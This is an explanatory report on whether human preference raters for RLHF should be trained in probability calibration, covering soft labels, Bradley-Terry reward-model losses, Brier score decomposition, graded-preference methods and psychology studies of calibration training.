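# Should human feedback providers be trained in probability before labelling uncertain cases?

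## What raters judge, and what it means to be good at judging under doubt

Developers of AI chatbots pay people to compare the answers that their models write, then train later versions of the models on those judgments. These people are called annotators, labellers or feedback providers in the literature, and "raters" in this report. Raters are often unsure which of two answers is better. Psychologists and weather forecasters have studied for decades how well people express such doubt in numbers, and whether practice helps. There is less research on whether raters should get that kind of practice before they label uncertain cases. No published experiment seems to have taught general probability to raters of language models and then measured the resulting model, so the evidence has to come from other settings, some similar to the rater's job and others very different.

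Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer. Answer A gives the Suez Canal. Answer B gives the Panama Canal, but is just as fluent and adds a few true remarks about its locks. The rater doesn't know which is right, and has two minutes and no search engine. The rater leans towards A, at maybe two to one, and clicks "A is better". This is correct, as the Suez Canal is more than twice as long, but the dataset now holds the same entry that a canal engineer who was certain would have produced. An entry that names one option and records no doubt is a hard label. A soft label would spread probability over the options, say 67% A and 33% B.

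### From a click to a trained model

Developers use such clicks to shape a chatbot's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. It starts with a model that can already follow a user's question. For each of many prompts, raters compare the model's answers. Where several raters have judged the same pair, the developers combine their verdicts, often by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists this as a separate step. The developers then fit a reward model to the verdicts. This is usually a copy of the same language model, altered to return a single number for any answer, higher for the sort of answer that raters preferred. Finally, the chatbot writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model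 scores them without any rater needing to look at them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

So one wrong click about canals does almost no harm, but a habit that many raters share can do a lot. If raters who cannot check a fact tend to choose the longer answer, the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher, and the chatbot will become wordy. Lambert's chapter on preference data lists verbosity among the biases that can pass from the data into the finished model.

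RLHF is now "just one piece of post-training", as Lambert puts it. The labs do not publish how much of their feedback still comes from people rather than from AI models, but some of it does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection".

Rating forms often let raters do more than choose between A and B. A common form has five points, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Lambert reports that developers in those projects still reduced the grades to a binary signal before training the reward model. The grades do not really measure doubt, because "A is slightly better" can come from a rater who is sure of a small difference or from one who is unsure of a large one. If a rater's probability were recorded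 instead, say 67%, what the reward model learned from it would depend on its loss function.

### Doubt about facts, instructions and taste

Real datasets contain harder examples than the canal case, where the rater lacks a fact. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two public collections of comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and sorted the reasons raters disagreed. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, and a rater who doesn't know number theory can only guess which answer is better. One of the answers offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and doesn't find a generator.

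Another prompt asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One answer describes the server's merits in the first person, and the other acts as the server and prints a command prompt. A rater can fully understand both answers and still not know which one the user wanted. The rater's instructions can be just as ambiguous. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that this leaves them unsure whether to apply company policy, the community's standards or their own.

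Raters also judge matters of taste. The same collections include two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", and a rater can't use facts or clarification to settle which is the better poem.

Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs of answers on which raters disagreed. They traced 20% of these pairs in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2 to underspecified requests, and 14% and 24% to errors in the answers. Length played a part in 38% and 44%. These shares overlap because one pair can have several causes, and the coders who assigned the causes by hand agreed only moderately. The shares also leave out pairs on which all the raters held the same wrong belief, since those raters didn't disagree, so the figures for errors may well understate how often raters don't know the facts.

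*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) instead divides the causes of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors, and *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) uses a similar division for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. These divisions suit researchers who want to model disagreement, but the relevant question for checking a probability is what would settle the doubt.

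A rater who gave 67% on the canal question can check an atlas to see whether the choice was right, and after a few hundred such cases can see whether answers given at 67% were right about that often. An unclear instruction has no answer to check until somebody entitled to decide says what it meant. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers did this by answering raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. A rater could in principle have assigned a probability to their reply beforehand, but it would have been a probability about what the researchers intended.

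Probabilities are harder to check for matters of taste than for matters of fact, because only factual questions plainly have an answer to check them against. Preferences can also be unstable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices between chatbot answers after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons, and slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers dropped them when they tested models. Ten people is a tiny group, but Xu and Jurgens cite a study across four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. If someone is "90% sure" of preferring A on Monday and picks B on Thursday, it is not obvious which choice the 90% should be checked against. People also disagree about what a label means when the question has no factual answer.

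In a factual comparison, the chosen answer only has to be better than the other, as Lambert points out, and both may be wrong. The probability that A is correct can therefore be very different from the probability that A is better, so a project that asks for probabilities has to specify which one.

### Scoring a rater's probabilities

*The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a psychology report, opens with the canal question, in which readers choose the longer canal and estimate the probability that they are right. This is the classic exercise in research on confidence, and it has the same structure as a comparison of two chatbot answers.

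Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If they are well calibrated, 80% of the claims they give 80% are true. Plous explains in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that calibration makes little sense for a single judgment. Measuring it reliably takes hundreds. Overconfidence means stating more confidence than one's accuracy supports, and underconfidence means stating less. In an experiment by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, but their average confidence was 68%. Across several such studies, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that overconfidence was greatest when people were close to guessing and shrank as accuracy rose towards 80%. Above that, people were often underconfident. This is awkward for RLHF because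 raters are close to guessing on most of the pairs that call for a probability.

An average can also hide miscalibration. Plous imagines someone who says 60% on half the questions and 100% on the other half, and is right on 80% of each. Average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, yet every statement of confidence is off by twenty points.

A base rate is how common something is in the group of cases the current one comes from. If earlier checks found a wrong date in 5 of every 100 of a chatbot's history answers, a rater should start with a 5% estimate that the next answer has one. A vague feeling that something is off should raise that estimate only a little.

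An interval judgment is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. For example, a rater might give a range for the average score, from 1 to 5, that a large panel would award an answer. People tend to make their ranges far too narrow. Plous reports on studies that collected nearly 15,000 judgments in total and asked for 98% ranges. The ranges contained the true value 68% of the time.

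A rater can be well calibrated without knowing much about individual cases, by working out their overall success rate and giving it as the probability every time. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes this point about rain forecasts, noting that calibrated forecasts are not hard to produce if we ignore how much information they carry. A rater who always gives the same probability lacks resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently.

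The Brier score reflects both. For one event it is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A rater who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. If a rater believes the chance is q and states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q, so raters do best by stating the probability they believe.

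Averaged over many cases, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

To compute miscalibration and resolution, we group the cases by the probability the rater stated. Miscalibration is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and its success rate (the share of its cases the rater got right), averaged over all cases. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall success rate, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall success rate. It is a property of the cases, and the rater cannot reduce it by choosing different wording.

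Suppose two raters are each right on 70% of their comparisons. Rater A reports 70% confidence every time. Rater B reports 95% confidence on half the cases, and is right on 90% of them, but reports 55% on the rest, and is right on 50% of those.

| | Stated probability | Rate of being right | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
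| Rater B | 95% / 55% | 90% / 50% | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.1725 |
| Rater B, corrected | 90% / 50% | 90% / 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

A is perfectly calibrated, while B overstates their confidence by five points on every case, but B is much more useful. B's 95% labels are right 90% of the time, so a project can largely trust them. B's 55% labels are right only half the time, so the project can send those cases to a specialist or discard them. Three in ten of A's labels are wrong, and nothing indicates which ones.

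The last row of the table shows B's numbers after recalibration, a mathematical correction that replaces 95% with 90% and 55% with 50%. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* calculates the parts of the score from comparisons like this one. Recalibration improves B's score by 0.0025, which is the amount of B's miscalibration. The recalibrated score is 0.04 better than the score for always stating the base rate, and this difference is B's resolution. No such correction exists for A. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, say that statistics can always enforce calibration in principle but cannot improve resolution. Recalibration requires known-answer items, meaning tasks whose correct answer the project has already established, because without them nobody could learn that B's 95% should be 90%.

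These numbers make B look a little too good, because five points of overconfidence is mild. If everyone in the study of children's drawings had said 68% every time and been right on 53%, their Brier score would have been about 0.27, worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50% without looking at the drawings.

### The judgment and its expression

Training might teach raters to state probabilities, to start from base rates, or to give ranges that match their uncertainty. Each of these might change a rater's judgment or only how the rater expresses it. If B learns to say 90% instead of 95% but still picks the same answers, only the expression has changed. The judgment changes if a rater shown the fluent paragraph on the Panama Canal learns to ask how often fluent paragraphs are wrong, and then picks the other answer.

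Overconfidence does not seem to come only from misreading the scale. Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein gave one group a twenty-minute lecture on odds and probabilities, with a chart to convert between them. According to Plous, the listeners still gave odds of at least 50 to 1 when about 4 to 1 was right.

The two kinds of change differ greatly in value to a feedback project. A perfect lesson in expression would gain rater B 0.0025, and the project could get the same gain from a correction afterwards. If the project stores only hard labels, the lesson doesn't change the data, and A and B look equally good because each is right on 70% of their comparisons.

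## How a stated probability changes what the reward model learns

A reward model gives each answer a single number, so a rater's doubt can only show up in the gap between two numbers. Most developers link that gap to preferences through the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let d be the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B. Then

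P(rater prefers A) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, a gap of 1.10 means 75%, and a gap of 2.94 means 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. The gap is also the logarithm of the odds, so the rater who leaned two to one towards the Suez Canal would put it at ln 2, or 0.69.

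*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, presents the model as useful because it leads to a simple loss, not because it captures every reason why preferences vary.

### Where a soft label stops the gap

Suppose the label for a pair is q, the probability that A is better. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, train on the cross-entropy loss

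L(d) = −q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln σ(−d)

The slope of ln σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the slope of ln σ(−d) is −σ(d). So

L′(d) = −q(1 − σ(d)) + (1 − q)σ(d) = σ(d) − q

The slope is zero when σ(d) = q, which means that the reward model's probability matches the label. Solving for d gives

d = ln(q / (1 − q))

Since σ(d) rises with d, the slope is negative below this point and positive above it, and the loss has no other minimum.

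If the evidence for a pair supports 75%, a rater who says 75% puts the reward gap at ln 3, or 1.10. An overconfident rater who says 95% puts it at 2.94, and an underconfident one who says 65% puts it at 0.62. Log odds change faster near 0% and 100%, so overconfidence distorts the gap more here than underconfidence of the same size. Saying 95% instead of 75% moves the gap by 1.85, while saying 55% moves it by only 0.90.

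A wrong gap can also make the reward model misrank answers that raters never compared directly. Suppose the same prompt has a third answer, C, and a well-calibrated rater gives C a 90% chance of being better than B. That puts C 2.20 above B. If the label for A against B is the correct 75%, A sits 1.10 above B, and C is the best of the three. If the label is 95%, A sits 2.94 above B and the reward model ranks A over C. This reversal comes from uneven miscalibration, since the ranking would stay the same if the raters overstated every gap in proportion, for example by doubling it.

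The size of the reward gap between answers A and B matters even when the ranking is right. During reinforcement learning, developers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting from its starting point. Under the standard formula, which Liu and colleagues also use, the ideal chatbot's odds of writing A rather than B are its original odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the reward gap and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, a label of 75% for A triples the odds and a label of 95% multiplies them by 19. A weaker penalty widens the difference.

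A hard label sets q to 1. The loss becomes −ln σ(d), with slope −(1 − σ(d)), which is never zero. Each repetition of the same hard label therefore pushes the gap up a little further, without limit, though the push weakens from 0.5 at a gap of zero to 0.25 at 1.10 and about 0.05 at 2.94. Nothing in the label makes training stop at 1.10. Real gaps stay finite because training ends after a finite number of steps and each pair shares its parameters with thousands of others.

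In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a plain Bradley-Terry reward model on HelpSteer2 and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The model scored the worse answer higher in 433 pairs, by an average of 3.8, which in Bradley-Terry terms is 98% confidence in the worse answer. Their own method, which learns from graded preferences, made 282 errors with an average gap of 0.5. The drop in the number of errors is reliable, but the smaller gap may be partly a change of units, because the method includes a penalty that keeps its reward scale small.

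### What votes can recover

Hard labels can still preserve uncertainty. If 100 raters judge one pair and 75 choose A, their average loss is −0.75 ln σ(d) − 0.25 ln σ(−d), which is the same as the soft-label loss for 75%. The reward gap d therefore settles at 1.10, even though no rater stated a probability. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes soft labels made by averaging raters' binary votes. A project with one vote per pair gets some of the same effect, because the reward model treats similar pairs similarly, so opposing votes on them partly offset each other.

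A few raters' votes give only a rough estimate of how the whole population would vote. For m raters drawn at random, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows that the vote share is right on average and has variance p(1 − p)/m, where p is the share in the whole population. If p is 75% and there are three raters, the standard deviation is 25 percentage points, and all three choose the same answer 44% of the time. Majority voting then discards the little information in the split, since 2 to 1 and 3 to 0 become the same label.

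Even a perfectly measured vote share shows how raters split, which can differ greatly from how unsure they are. If every rater is 51% sure of A, they all click A and the reward gap grows without limit, whereas their stated probabilities would have held it at 0.04. The opposite also happens. If 75 people are certain they prefer one Jabberwocky recipe and 25 are certain they prefer the other, the share is 75% even though nobody is unsure.

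Votes reveal individual raters' doubt only when it leads them to choose differently, either because they know different things or because they waver. Real raters waver, so a pure case of the 51% problem must be rare. But a milder form seems likely whenever all the raters lack the same fact and see the same cue, such as fluent prose.

### Random error and shared bias

Suppose 75% of raters would prefer A to B, but one click in ten is a slip that records the opposite choice. The recorded share for A is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and the reward gap is 0.85 instead of 1.10. Collecting more labels reduces sampling error and keeps A ahead, but it doesn't restore the missing 0.25, because slips always pull the share towards an even split.

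Random scatter in stated probabilities does little harm. The loss is linear in the stated probability q, so the reward model learns from the average label, and labels of 65% and 85% produce the same reward gap as two labels of 75%. Averaging does not remove a bias that raters share, such as the overconfidence psychologists find in most people on hard questions. If every rater says 95% when the right answer is 75%, the average stays at 95% however many raters the project hires.

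Shared bias in the choice itself is worse, because a majority vote amplifies it. If each rater has a 60% chance of picking a longer, wrong answer, a majority of three picks it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it 98% of the time. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared outputs of different quality levels and tended to prefer the better ones. About 66% of that advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps the excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it. Some of this may be legitimate, since a better answer often needs more words. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may also reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong.

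Liu and colleagues argue for finer labels on the assumption that raters' labels are right on average. They support this assumption with the example of an English fair where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The mean guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Under that assumption, they prove that a reward model with limited data learns at least as well from graded labels as from binary ones. In their experiments, reward models trained on five-level labels scored higher on RewardBench than models trained on binary labels, by 81.0% to 76.7% with one base model and 85.8% to 82.4% with another.

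Those gains are large, but the labels did not come from people. Liu and colleagues took probabilities from an existing reward model and drew both kinds of label from them, which made the labels unbiased by construction. The result shows how much a project could gain from soft labels if its raters were already calibrated, but not whether raters are calibrated or can become so.

Some shared errors are easier to repair than others. Afsharrad and colleagues deliberately corrupted the human grades in HelpSteer2. When they moved some or all of the grades by one level, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 on clean data. Their method learns the boundaries between grades from the data, so it can adjust for raters who consistently grade too high or too low, much as recalibration does for probabilities, but it cannot learn that raters chose the wrong answer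 because it was longer.

### What developers do with graded preferences

Public datasets rarely contain stated probabilities, but many contain grades of how strongly a rater preferred one answer to another. The best-known method for using these grades comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an Nvidia paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025. Raters marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better, which the researchers coded as m = 1, 2 or 3. The researchers then compared three losses that depend on d, the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the other.

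| | Formula | Loss if d = 1 and m = 3 | Loss if d = −3 and m = 3 | RewardBench, from scratch | RewardBench, after regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −ln σ(d) | 0.31 | 3.05 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | −ln σ(d − m) | 2.13 | 6.00 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | −m ln σ(d) | 0.94 | 9.15 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The margin loss, which comes from Meta's Llama 2, heavily penalizes a gap of 1 between the two responses' scores when the rater said "much better", even though the reward model has ranked them correctly. The scaled loss, which was new, has the same effect as copying a "much better" pair into the dataset three times. It penalizes a small gap in the right direction only lightly, but penalizes the reward model very heavily for getting a strong preference backwards.

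The scaled loss did best whether the researchers started from an ordinary language model or from one they had already trained to predict helpfulness scores. Extrapolating the model's weights then raised the score to 94.1, the highest on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time. But the scaled loss led the other losses by about one point, and the researchers picked each model's checkpoint by its RewardBench score.

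No single loss has worked best in every test. Afsharrad and colleagues compared the margin loss, the scaled loss and a soft-label loss on two datasets with three base models each. On RewardBench, the scaled loss did best in three of the six settings, the soft-label loss in two and the margin loss in one. In the older *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), soft labels on ambiguous pairs did not help the reward model tell similar answers apart, but a margin helped slightly.

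None of these results tests probabilities that raters stated. In the comparison by Afsharrad and colleagues, developers chose the soft labels, assigning 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% to the four grades from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". This example comes from Apple's 2024 work on its language models, and *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a similar preference loss for the next generation.

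The scaled loss doesn't contain a probability either. It has no minimum for a single pair, because multiplying by m can triple the push to separate the two scores but doesn't set a gap at which the push ends. The pairs with the most visible doubt were also removed before training. Wang and colleagues dropped the 10% of tasks on which raters' grades were furthest apart, then the 22% of samples whose average grade rounded to zero, which they described as "low-confidence preferences". This was sensible for their purposes, since restoring the widely spread tasks lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7, but it means that a leading recipe deals with uncertain cases largely by deleting them.

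### "Much better" is not "probably better"

The canal question shows why a grade is a poor substitute for a probability. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, raters should choose "much better" when one answer is right and the other is wrong, as they are here. A rater who cannot check the answers and gives A a 67% chance of being right would therefore click "A is much better". If both answers were correct but one had a slightly tidier layout, the rater could be 98% sure that the tidier one was better and still click "slightly better".

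The scaled loss and the hand-set soft labels both treat the canal preference as the stronger one, although the rater was more confident about the layout pair. The scaled loss gives the canal pair three times the weight of the layout pair. The soft labels assign the canal click 95%, which implies a gap of 2.94, while the rater's own probability implies 0.69. They assign the layout click 75%, which implies a gap of 1.10, while the rater's 98% implies 3.89.

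Probabilities should not automatically replace grades, because a rater can be more certain about a less important difference. A reward gap of 3.89 for tidier layout is larger than the 2.20 for a factual error that a rater is 90% sure of, though most users would care far more about the error. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) gives the chance of preferring A as σ(gap / noise), where the noise depends on the prompt. A gap of 1.10 with noise of 1 and a gap of 2.20 with noise of 2 both give 75%, so choices alone cannot distinguish a small, clear difference from a large, unclear one. A project that wants to know both the size of a difference and how clear it is has to ask raters about each.

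Grades carry some information about doubt. Wang and colleagues argue that raters make more mistakes on slight preferences, so giving these less weight protects the reward model. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated their comparisons after three days chose the same side in 34 of the 46 cases they had first graded "much better" and in 17 of the 29 they had graded "slightly better". *Emotion Ratings* (2021) had three annotators rate both the intensity of the emotion in a sentence and their own confidence. The two ratings correlated at between 0.50 and 0.64. The annotators were never unsure about the strongest emotions, but they were often sure about weak ones too.

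Khorasani and colleagues found the same asymmetry in HelpSteer3, a later and larger dataset. They hid one rater's judgment and looked at pairs on which all the remaining raters agreed. When the others' grades were weak, the hidden rater still agreed with them 96% of the time. Selecting pairs with agreement raises that figure, so it cannot be used as the probability that "slightly better" stands for. It is still far above the 65% or 75% that a developer might assign by hand.

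Liu and colleagues propose telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer that answer. Raters who chose that label would then be giving a probability, and would need to be good at estimating it.

Suppose training teaches a rater to say 75% instead of 95%. If the project records that number and uses the cross-entropy loss, the reward gap falls from 2.94 to 1.10. The plain, margin and scaled losses don't use the stated probability, so with them the training helps only if it changes the rater's choice or grade. Training raters solely to state probabilities more accurately is therefore worth considering only in projects that record the probability and use it in the loss.

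## Calibration training: practice with feedback on probabilities and ranges

Psychologists have tried to teach people calibration since the 1950s, mostly through practice. People answer questions with known answers, state how sure they are, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. In most studies this reduces overconfidence, at least on the kind of question practised. The evidence is much weaker that it helps people tell their good judgments from their bad ones, which would be more useful to a feedback project.

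### A training session

A trainee is asked whether the spleen filters blood or lymph, picks an answer, and states a probability from 50% to 100% that it is right. A probability below 50% would mean that they should have picked the other answer. Some courses reveal the correct answer after each question and others after a block of questions. After the block, the trainee also sees a calibration record. The record shown here is for an invented trainee called Baruch, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981) used it in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration* to explain calibration to people before a quiz.

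| Baruch said | Times | Times right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 60% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 70% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 75% | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 100% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

Baruch got 72 of the 100 questions right, and his average confidence was also 72%, yet a fifth of the answers he was certain about were wrong. He should say something like 80% when he feels certain, and perhaps 60% when he feels he is guessing. The second figure is tentative because someone who is guessing gets at least 18 out of 30 questions right about 18% of the time. A hundred questions can expose false certainty, but they give little information about the middle of the scale. Bouleau, Lebreton and Jacquemet (2025), in *Large-scale experimental investigation of the reliability of confidence measures*, found that people's confidence estimates reached a plateau of reliability after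 roughly 50 trials, and were more stable than their accuracy. A calibration record needs both confidence and accuracy, separately for each level of confidence, so 50 questions is a bare minimum.

In the next block, the trainee tries to apply the correction. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* gives the example of someone who is right about only 65% of the claims they rate as 80% likely, and who could say 65% whenever they feel that same level of confidence.

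Trainees seem to need to see how their own estimates turned out. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave about half of their 71 participants three pages of instructions on probability and calibration, and the experimenter explained Baruch's table aloud. The rest got short instructions. Both groups were overconfident by about ten points, and the long instructions made no significant difference to any measure. The lecture on odds described earlier failed in much the same way.

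Some courses also teach trainees how to arrive at a number. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested one that includes two exercises for this. In the first, the equivalent-bet test, a rater who claims to be 80% sure that answer A is right about the canals chooses between two imaginary games. One pays $1,000 if A is right, and the other pays $1,000 on 80% of spins of a wheel. A rater who prefers the wheel is less than 80% sure and should lower the number, while one who prefers to bet on A should raise it. They repeat the choice with a wheel set to the new number until they have no preference. The rater who leaned two to one towards the Suez Canal would reach that point at 67%.

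The bet can only reveal what someone already believes, so a rater who is certain that the Panama Canal is longer will bet on it.

In the other exercise, which the psychologist Gary Klein calls a premortem, trainees make an estimate, assume that it is wrong, explain how that could have happened, and revise it. In an older version, people list reasons why their chosen answer might be wrong. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff describe an earlier experiment, which they ran with Asher Koriat, in which listing reasons reduced overconfidence. But Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, report that a later study of forecasts found no such benefit, and that unpublished attempts to repeat the result have also failed.

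### What people learn from feedback

In the classic training study, *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, each followed by detailed feedback on their results. Calibration improved considerably, and almost all the gain came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to need no training on some tasks, but they were probably unusual. Only 6 of the 71 participants in the 1981 experiment were "pretty well calibrated".

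One session produced nearly all the improvement, which is encouraging for a feedback project. But the session was substantial, with 200 questions followed by a personal discussion, and the content of the feedback matters a lot. With outcome feedback, people learn whether an answer was right. Performance feedback describes their judgments as a whole, as Baruch's table does. Environmental feedback is information about the subject, for example that a high fever is a sign of pneumonia.

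Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared performance feedback with environmental feedback. They showed 84 students, none of whom knew much about art history, 100 slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. The students then spent 45 minutes in one of three groups. One group saw their own calibration records and got personal advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities. Another heard a half-hour lecture on art history. The control group did an unrelated task. All of them then judged 100 new slides. These are the results for the harder half of the slides, before and after:

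| | Overconfidence | Resolution | Right answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration record | 18.8 → 10.6 points | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 points | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% | 0.287 → 0.233 |
| No training | 18.8 → 16.8 points | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% | 0.286 → 0.273 |

The calibration record reduced overconfidence but did not improve resolution. The lecture improved resolution but did not change overconfidence overall, and on the easier slides it raised overconfidence from 4 to 11 points. Stone and Opel suspect that the lecturer presented the features of each period as firm rules, so the students thought they had learned more than they had.

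A feedback project should prefer the lecture. Only the lecture group's Brier score on the hard slides improved reliably more than the control group's. The lecture also raised the share of right answers by 14 percentage points, so it would have improved even a dataset that recorded labels without probabilities. The students who saw their calibration records chose the right answer barely more often than before. After training, their Brier score on the hard slides was still 0.259, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

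Telling people how good their resolution is doesn't seem to improve it. In Benson and Önkal (1992), *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. According to Stone and Opel, people given feedback on their calibration became better calibrated, mostly by becoming less overconfident, but those given feedback on their resolution did not improve on any measure.

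A labelling project would probably want to train people online, without an expert reviewing each person's graph. The evidence for online training is weaker. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, ran a forecasting tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the app's training took under 30 minutes. It modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores, even though the training wasn't specific to football. The researchers call this a proof of concept because the effect was small.

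*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two larger experiments, with 610 and 871 people, who chose the more populous of two cities and stated their confidence. One group learned after every question whether they were right. Another group also saw a score that depended on their confidence, and after each block learned how over- or underconfident they had been. Calibration improved in neither group. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* (2026) reports four more experiments in which feedback failed, though their task, judging how well one has learned a list of words, is less like a rater's. Martin and Mandel's result should probably count for more than the app study, because their samples were much larger and choosing between two options with a stated confidence is closer to what a rater does.

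Sieck and Arkes used a task even closer to that of raters who have to judge what users would prefer, because participants were predicting other people's opinions. They read five facts about a real survey respondent, such as age and religious attendance, and guessed whether that person thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. In one experiment, participants learned the right answer after each of 120 guesses and were just as overconfident on the next 60. In another, showing participants a bar chart of their confidence and accuracy had no effect either. Confidence fell only when participants had to recall their own figures and work out how far to adjust, and then only from about 75% to 71%.

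This small change also improved participants' choices, even though the training was aimed at confidence, because people who trusted themselves less looked for help. In the last experiment, participants could consult a statistical formula that predicted the respondents' opinions better than they did. Those who had worked through their own record consulted it on 68% of cases, against 48% in the control group, and they were right 68% of the time instead of 64%. The same could happen on a project that stores only hard labels, if its raters can search for facts or pass a pair to a specialist, but a rater with two minutes and no search engine can't get that help.

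### Seventy intelligence analysts

Kelly and Mandel tested a course that Hubbard Decision Research sells to organisations. It takes three to four hours online and includes 100 true/false questions and 100 questions that ask for a 90% range, all with feedback. Before the course, 70 Canadian intelligence analysts judged 20 statements about which of two cities had more people, and gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 cities. After the course, usually within a few days, they answered 40 new questions of similar difficulty. The study had no control group.

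The ranges became much better calibrated (d = 1.05, meaning that the average improvement was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the analysts' individual improvements). On the true/false questions, the analysts were underconfident before the course, although Kelly and Mandel had expected overconfidence, and they were more underconfident after it (d = 0.37). Their accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Their stated confidence must have fallen by more than their accuracy, since they became more underconfident. Analysts whose ranges improved a lot were no more likely than others to improve on the true/false questions (the correlation was −0.06).

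After the course, the analysts' ranges still missed the truth well over ten points too often, while their confidence on true/false questions was too low by a similar amount. Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1. That average alone makes the course look almost perfectly effective, because the two errors are in opposite directions and nearly cancel.

### Better judgment or lower confidence?

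Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered the analysts' confidence but did not make them better at monitoring their own judgment. Confidence fell on both tasks, whereas better monitoring should have led the analysts to raise it where it was too low and reduce it where it was too high. Better monitoring should also have produced some link between the gains on the two tasks, since both drew on knowledge of the same cities.

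There are several objections to this. Without a control group, we can't tell how much confidence would have fallen anyway on a second test, though it probably wouldn't have fallen much, since overconfidence in Stone and Opel's control group fell by only two to three points. More seriously, Kelly and Mandel compared each analyst's average confidence with their average accuracy. Good self-monitoring means being more confident when right than when wrong (resolution), and the analysts could have improved at that without changing either average. The lack of correlation is also weak evidence, because individual gains were mostly noise. With only 20 questions per test, luck alone moves a person's accuracy by about nine points in either direction.

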